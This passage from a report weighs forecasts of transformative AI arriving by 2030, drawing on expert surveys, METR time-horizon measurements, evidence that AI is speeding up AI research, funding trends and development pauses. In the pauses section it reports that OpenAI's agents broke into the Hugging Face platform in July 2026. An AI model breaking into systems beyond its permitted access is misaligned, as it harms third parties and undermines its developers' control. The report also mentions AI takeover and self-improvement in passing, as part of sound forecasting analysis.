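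Yet if forecasters really did have independent evidence, a simple average would be the wrong way to combine it. Suppose the three invented forecasters all began at the same probability and then each saw different, independent evidence. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let O₀ be the odds they all started with, and O₁, O₂ and O₃ the odds each of them reached. Someone who had seen all the evidence should have odds of:

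O = O₀ × (O₁ / O₀) × (O₂ / O₀) × (O₃ / O₀)

If the three forecasters all started at 10%, the combined probability is 43%. If they started at 20%, it is 13%, because the forecasters who ended at 15% and 5% must then have seen evidence against early arrival. The same three forecasts can therefore support a figure close to even odds or well below one in five. An average makes more sense when people have seen much the same evidence and interpret it differently, which seems closer to the real situation. But this weakens Ord's point that experts from different fields bring different evidence. A simple average captures less of their combined knowledge the more their evidence differs.

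Averaging also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. FutureSearch compares forecasts of when most purely cognitive work could be automated, but acknowledges that this definition is a bit of a stretch for some of the researchers. Greenblatt's 50% within five years, for example, is for the full automation of AI research. Suppose the invented forecaster's 50% was also for that, and she thought there was a 60% chance that transformative AI would exist by the end of 2030 if AI research had been automated by then. If transformative AI requires automated AI research first, her figure for it would be 30%, and the equally weighted mixture would fall from 23% to 17%.

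## The case for well under one in five by 2030

Many people who study AI would call even Ord's one in five too high. Some think AI lacks abilities that current tests don't measure, and that developing them will take decades or a new kind of method. Others expect firms and governments to adopt AI slowly, as they did earlier technologies. Large panels of researchers and forecasters also give late dates, which imply a chance of roughly 4% to 14% of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030, depending on which milestone is used.

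### Skills that tests do not measure

Medicine shows the difference between passing a test and doing a job. AI can already make an accurate diagnosis, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment means responding as the patient's needs change (80,000 Hours, 2025). That work is much harder to check than code, and each case takes six months to produce a result.

People also learn on the job. A new employee improves over months by seeing what worked, what failed and what colleagues do differently. A language model can keep notes, but its developer doesn't usually retrain it on each customer's work, so it may handle the hundredth case much as it did the first.

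Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI in early 2025, has some of the longest timelines of any specialist. In Habryka's 2023 discussion, his median for replacing 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away. By 2025, his median for automating remote work was 2045. In a podcast excerpted in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Grilo, 2025), Erdil said it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. His colleague Matthew Barnett said it would take 10 to 15.

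Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed Moravec's paradox, which is that tasks people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for them. Common sense and the ability to act independently may also be easy for people and hard for machines. If so, AI's results in mathematics are poor evidence of how soon it could run a business. Erdil also expects AI to transform the economy mainly by automating ordinary work of every kind, rather than by producing brilliant researchers. On that view, automating AI research matters much less than Kokotajlo thinks.

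But transformative AI doesn't have to be good at every job. A system could be bad at nursing and still be able to overpower a government. The missing skills delay its arrival only if it needs them to take over or to double the rate of technological progress. It probably needs some of them, since a takeover would be a long, messy project that no one could rehearse, and faster technological progress requires experiments in the physical world. Erdil has also shortened his own forecast. In 2023 his median for remote work was forty years away, in 2063, and within two years he had brought it forward by about 18 years.

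### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. A new method can appear in months, but organisations then have to test the products, train staff and rearrange their work, and they go more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

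This argument is strongest against predictions that AI will soon affect growth or unemployment. It is weaker against predictions that transformative AI will arrive soon, because such AI could exist before it had any customers.

Slow adoption could still delay the ability itself. Developers learn where a product fails by putting it to use, and in areas such as driving, safety limits how fast they can do this. They also need revenue to pay for computing power. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue sharply without adding staff. If the first group is right, investment could fall well before 2030.

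80,000 Hours expects progress to run into bottlenecks by about 2030 even without a crash, and says a recession, a pandemic or a war between great powers could bring them sooner. However, bottlenecks that arrive around 2030 would mostly reduce the chance of transformative AI after that date rather than in the next four years.

The same newsletter noted in June 2025 that neither markets nor governments were behaving as if a civilisation-defining technology was close. That evidence is weaker today because investors are putting so much money into AI, although they could make it back from a very useful technology that never becomes transformative.

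### Whether current methods are enough

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, which he thinks leaves them without a good model of the physical world, lasting memory or a real ability to plan. He wants AI to learn to predict how the world changes, using video and other sensory data, and to choose its actions based on those predictions.

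Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. He would combine them with systems that apply explicit rules to symbols. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, but AI has since solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. His narrower point about unfamiliar cases could still hold, because the benchmark doesn't test how a system handles an unexpected problem in a hospital or a factory. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher François Chollet also thinks the current approach is fatally flawed, and the new ideas it needs may take time to find.

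It is possible to work out how sure of this a sceptic has to be. Let q be the probability that transformative AI requires a new method. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 50% if current methods are enough and 5% if they aren't. Then:

P = 50% × (1 − q) + 5% × q

This gives 20% when q is two-thirds and 10% when q is 89%. So to get down to 10%, someone who accepts the early forecasters' odds for current methods must be almost 90% sure that those methods will fail. If AI helps researchers find the new method and the chance in that case is 20% rather than 5%, no value of q brings the total below 20%.

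A recent poll suggests that many researchers do expect a quick breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI was loose, since a system had only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

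### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. For a survey in August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered. In a later survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted when AGI would arrive. Of the experts and superforecasters in that survey, 264 had also answered the first one in summer 2025.

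The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

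The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, 2050 as the year. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but chose 2047. Both years are earlier than ordinary medians because they exclude the possibility that AGI arrives later or never. The experts' other probabilities also assume arrival before 2100, so multiplying them by 80% gives a rough overall probability.

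| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The implied annual rate is about 1.6% until 2039, or a 6% chance over the four years to the end of 2030. The rate then rises to 2.6% between 2039 and 2050. If it is already rising before 2039, the chance by 2030 is lower than 6%.

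But these experts were not forecasting transformative AI. A company might build a system capable of taking over but never sell it. Another system might cost ten times as much as human labour, or do badly in one occupation, and still double the rate of technological progress.

Another question in the same survey comes closer. Panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. They gave only about a 20% chance to AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, which may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that many experts think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's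 definition of AGI. At a constant rate, a 35% chance by 2040 implies about 11% over the next four years, though AI would be able to cause such effects before they occurred.

The panel's members also disagree much more than its medians show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. The panel has since moved a little towards those leaders. Among people who answered both surveys, the expected impact in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

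### The 23% figure

One of the panel's earlier results, if read as a probability, would put its experts slightly above Ord. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

Critics objected to the choice of scenarios. Panelists had to pick between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario could be the closest match even if some of it didn't happen, so the chance of a best match is higher than the chance that everything in the scenario happens. The institute agreed to clarify that the figure was for a best match.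 One of the report's authors added that the question wasn't meant to cover the extremes, which other questions in the survey handled better.

The blogger titotal identified a different problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was.

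Let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should predict is:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Rearranging this gives her probability:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a panelist answers 23% and expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens. If she thinks 10% would choose "rapid" even when progress was slower, her own probability of rapid progress is 16%. If she thinks 20% would, it is only 4%. These figures assume that she gives the share she expects on average, which is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule. If she instead misread the question and gave her own probability, that probability is 23%. One superforecaster on the panel has admitted doing this, and nobody knows how many others did, so there is no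 way to recover what the experts believed.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by saying that it can score a prediction about a vote, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's, and said that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the other results stand but wanted the institute to ask for the probability directly as well. Those answers would have been much more useful to anyone comparing 20% with 50%.

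### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

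Survey respondents gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. Other respondents, asked when every occupation could be automated, gave even odds by 2098. A gap between answers to the two questions has appeared in all four surveys.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
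| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is odd, since every occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it assigns the versions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain it. Slow adoption shouldn't explain it either, since both versions are about what machines could do, not what employers will use. The researchers who ran the latest survey say the reason is unclear. Perhaps "every task" brings to mind a list of separate skills, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs and the parts of them that are hardest to automate.

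The question's wording changes the forecast for 2030 as well as for distant dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reports a 10% chance by 2027 that AI can do every task, but the chance that it can do every occupation doesn't reach 10% until 2037. If the annual rate is constant between the published points, the task wording implies about an 11% chance in the four years to the end of 2030, and the occupation wording about 3%.

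Estimates of very unlikely events can depend even more on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### From late dates to a figure for 2030

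The next table shows the probability that each late forecast implies for the four years to the end of 2030, assuming a constant annual rate from the date of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Published estimate | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines able to do every task | 50% by 2042 | 14% |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | 4% |
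| LEAP experts | AGI, as LEAP defines it | About 20% by 2039 | 6% |
| LEAP experts | Impact at least equal to agriculture's | 35% by 2040 | 11% |
| Erdil | Automation of remote work | 50% by 2045 | 13% |
| Erdil | Growth above 5% a year | 50% within about 35 years | 8% |

All six figures are well under 20%, but most of the milestones are harder to reach than transformative AI or come after it. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could certainly change civilisation, and less capable machines might also be able to. Anyone who accepts the 14% in the first row should therefore put the probability of transformative AI at 14% or higher, and could easily come close to Ord's estimate.

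The respondents' answers also predate the coding agents that became useful at the end of 2025. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. AI Impacts advises treating the numbers as rough estimates.

A 5% estimate for transformative AI therefore needs more support than the surveys provide. The best support would be a good reason to think that current methods can't produce the missing skills, and that AI won't help researchers replace those methods within four years.

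## Where the forecasts part and what the evidence shows

Forecasters who put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 50% and those who put it at 20% mostly agree on how well AI does on tests. They disagree about what the results mean for work that nobody has turned into a test, and about whether AI is already speeding up AI research. They also disagree about whether money will run out, or governments will step in, before AI becomes transformative. Companies and outside evaluators published much new evidence on these questions between September and November 2026.

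### From test tasks to real work

Early forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled contractors on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

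On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every two-hour task.

METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. It expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026), but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly everything, failures on a few long tasks determine its 50% horizon. In spring 2026, METR therefore gave the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours.

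A working year is about 2,000 hours. It is also the horizon that Kokotajlo now requires for an automated coder, at 80% success. If h is the present horizon in hours and d is the time it takes to double, the wait until AI can complete a year-long task is:

T = d × log₂(2000 / h)

Getting to 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings from 16 hours and just over nine from 3.1 hours. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, but the average doubling time since 2019 is 196 days. The table shows how the date depends on the doubling time and the required success rate.

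| Required success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | 2,000 hours, doubling every 4 months | 2,000 hours, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | Mid-2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 95% | 30 minutes | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2032 |
| 99% | 4 minutes | Early 2031 | Early 2034 |

The last two rows are rough because they extend the curve to success rates for which METR has too few tasks to report a horizon. Even so, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays the date by more than two and a half years at the fast rate. An error in the starting point matters much less, because if the 16-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time.

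After METR published the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the 50% standard. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a graph with such a low bar shows nothing about reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR replies to this kind of criticism that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates. Both can be right, because a horizon that starts at four minutes and doubles at the same rate as the others still takes years to reach 2,000 hours. Which success rate matters depends on how easily someone can catch a failure. A company can easily rerun a broken experiment, but an error that nobody notices for three months can ruin a project.

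METR updated its measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The article doesn't give the success rate. If it is the usual 50%, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 reaches 2,000 hours in about May 2028. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it reaches 2,000 hours in early 2029. With the slower doubling time of 196 days, the dates are autumn 2029 and the end of 2030. All four dates are two to four months earlier than in the table, so the new data mostly confirm the trend.

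*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical check of the earlier data, finds that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth since GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, was easy for this reason. But recent growth has come above that range. METR's figures rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. The greater worry is that difficulty might rise more steeply somewhere beyond 16 hours, where METR had almost no tasks to test this.

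METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each one is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, though someone who knew the project might do it much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried work that depends more on judgement. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities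 index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that data from inside AI companies make the usual charts obsolete. He estimates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend from models' scores on the Epoch index give task lengths, or "80% horizons", that are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had estimated that an expert who already knows a field could be up to ten times as fast as its contractors, which explains only part of the difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

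OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates that between March and October agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting a curve like METR's to each pair of success rates gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
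|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon is much shorter on OpenAI's real work than on METR's tests, but it has been growing almost as fast. If it keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in late 2030. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times as fast as METR's contractors, they do a contractor's year of work in 200 hours, and the horizon would reach that length in mid-2029.

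The 80% horizon supports Naam's view that progress has been slow, but the figures above measure that horizon poorly because it lies outside the range of the data. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give a doubling time of less than eight months. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The internal data are therefore strong evidence that agents are less useful than test results suggest, but weak evidence that they are improving slowly.

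### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published their findings on 5 November. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's broader judgement that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

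They are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They estimate that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 by which the pace has risen, and would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of this came from AI helping researchers, and that AI did little research alone.

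Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

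Staff surveys don't fill the gap. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised one of the company's surveys in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Code volume is no better a measure. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a company's code output only up to a limit. If output rises beyond that limit, either researchers must have changed what they work on or much of the extra code must add little.

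Anthropic's faster progress also has rival explanations. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

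Progress across the industry has quickened much less. Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's horizons for public models don't show a doubling of the pace either. In January METR calculated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 110 days in the estimate reported in November, although METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

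The forecaster Peter Wildeford replies that public models are the wrong ones to judge by, because companies have stronger unreleased models and run them with far more computing power than customers can use. This is a good reply for now, and it can be tested when those models go on sale.

OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents but still supply most of the ideas. By October a typical researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, up from half a day earlier in the year. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers attributed the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention but wasn't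 at all sure this would last.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The match with Anthropic's figure is partly a coincidence, since more productive staff don't speed up progress proportionally if computing power is scarce. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

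It seems likely, then, that AI is making research at the leading companies somewhere between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. If progress continues at twice its 2024–2025 pace, the four years to the end of 2030 will bring eight years' worth of progress at the old rate. That supports the case for 50%, but a forecaster who already expected AI to speed up research can't count it again in full. Explosive growth also requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to produce the next one sooner. METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would limit this effect in the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

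Some forecasters changed their estimates a lot after reading METR's findings. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". thezvi puts the probability of superhuman AI researchers by then at somewhat under 50%, and suspects in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people are correcting their earlier failure to take the companies' statements seriously. These changes don't add to the evidence, since nearly all of them respond to one report whose best data are secret.

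### Whether computing power and money keep growing

Much of the progress so far has come from bigger budgets for computing power. To keep raising those budgets, developers need revenue or investors who expect it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate when he wrote in 2026. Most of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, the growth rate depends on whether it can keep growing tenfold a year.

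OpenAI's internal spending on agents is growing too fast for any budget to sustain for long. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That was 62% more than in September, and a year of growth at that monthly rate would multiply the bill by more than 300. Cheaper models can offset part of this increase. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, outscored the older model on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

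Agents also use chips that could otherwise run the experiments they are meant to speed up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A company with ten times as many ideas but twice as many chips can run only twice as many experiments of the same size.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in coding, provides a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their computing budgets, spending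 on it can't keep growing faster than those budgets. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. If growth falls back to threefold a year at the start of 2028, the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours in late 2028, about five months later than without the slowdown. The 80% horizon reaches that length in spring 2030 instead of early 2029. A funding crash in 2027 would matter much more than one in 2029, because by 2029 most of the doublings on the fast trend would already have happened.

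So neither revenue nor computing power gives a strong reason to expect AI progress to halt in the next year or so. The evidence beyond that is thin. Revenue can't grow eightfold a year until 2030, so a forecaster who puts the probability at 50% has to expect AI to get most of the way to being transformative before that growth ends, or to earn enough from real work to pay for the remaining progress.

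### Pauses and policy

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. In September, after another incident, it told reporters it was pausing training of its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after that report.

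These pauses were too short to change a forecast for 2030 by themselves. Suppose the chance of arrival is 50% over four years, at a constant annual rate, and all progress stops for part of that period.

| Length of a complete halt | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Two weeks | 49.7% |
| One year | 41% |
| Two years | 29% |
| Two years and eight months | 20% |

A 50% forecast would fall to 20% only if every leading developer stopped for about two-thirds of the time left. A real pause would probably lower the risk by less than the table implies. If OpenAI stops, Anthropic, Google and Chinese companies can continue. Chip factories would also keep producing during a pause, so developers would have more computing power when they started again. Research outside the largest training runs might continue too.

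Safety concerns can slow a company without a formal pause. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved from other projects. Some of that work may make models more useful as well as safer, so it's hard to say how much capability research it displaced.

Political support for slowing down grew during the autumn. Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to limit its pace, and several proposals for independent auditing were moving through state legislatures and Congress. But audits reveal risks and don't necessarily stop anyone, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a two-year halt should lower a 50% estimate by only about two percentage points. Unless a long international halt becomes much more likely than it looked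 at the end of 2026, the case for 20% must rest mainly on technical difficulty.

### Track records

In August 2025, the best-known early forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, seemed to be failing. Its fastest projection gave AI an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, but GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. One commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) couldn't see how any model would manage eight times that by December. Another noted that AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% to 75% since the scenario appeared, about half the predicted gain.

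The commenter was right about December. But Claude Mythos Preview reached three to four hours in spring 2026, so the four hours that AI 2027 forecast came about three months late, or slightly more. The gap has since widened. AI 2027 forecast that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, but METR's measure stood at about a week. The scenario's forecast was more than 100 times Naam's figures for real research tasks.

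AI 2027 looks too cautious about research speed. According to thezvi, METR's estimate of a doubled research pace puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, agents can speed up research a good deal while still being far less independent than AI 2027 predicted. That would strengthen the argument for early arrival, even though the prediction about task length was wrong. If METR's estimate is too high, progress is behind the scenario on both research speed and task length.

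Forecasters who relied on slower trends did worse on the same measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but warned that the pace might have increased in 2024. At the seven-month rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the horizon would have reached just under four hours by spring 2026. It was actually at least 16 hours. METR's team also didn't expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

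These results, and the fact that most experts underestimated benchmark scores, favour people who expected fast progress on tasks with checkable answers. The record on other work favours the sceptics, or at least doesn't count against them. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and his view had already implied roughly that pattern. Since transformative AI probably needs both kinds of ability, neither record settles how much weight to give forecasters who expect it early.

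### What would settle it

Waiting to see whether transformative AI arrives would settle very little by 2030. The annual rate is 5.4% on the 20% view and 15.9% on the 50% view, so the chance of getting through a year without arrival is 94.6% or 84.1%. The ratio between them is:

0.946 / 0.841 ≈ 1.12

A year without arrival therefore favours the 20% view by only about 1.12 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would then think the 20% view 53% likely to be right. Their probability of arrival by the end of 2030 would fall from 35% to 27%, but almost entirely because one less year remains. Even four years without arrival would favour the 20% view by only 1.6 to 1. Arrival in the first year would favour the 50% view by about three to one, but nobody could use that information to prepare.

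Intermediate results can be much stronger evidence than years without arrival. Suppose a result has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if the 50% view is right, and a 20% chance if the 20% view is right. Seeing it would favour the 50% view by three to one. It would take more than nine years without arrival to favour the 20% view as strongly.

OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is one of the best candidates for testing the forecasts against each other. If its 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, the rate should rise from 35% to about two-thirds by the end of 2027. A rate still below half would favour the later view. The comparison needs a fixed set of tasks, because otherwise researchers will keep giving better agents harder work. Success rates at 80% and above on shorter tasks would show whether reliability is also improving.

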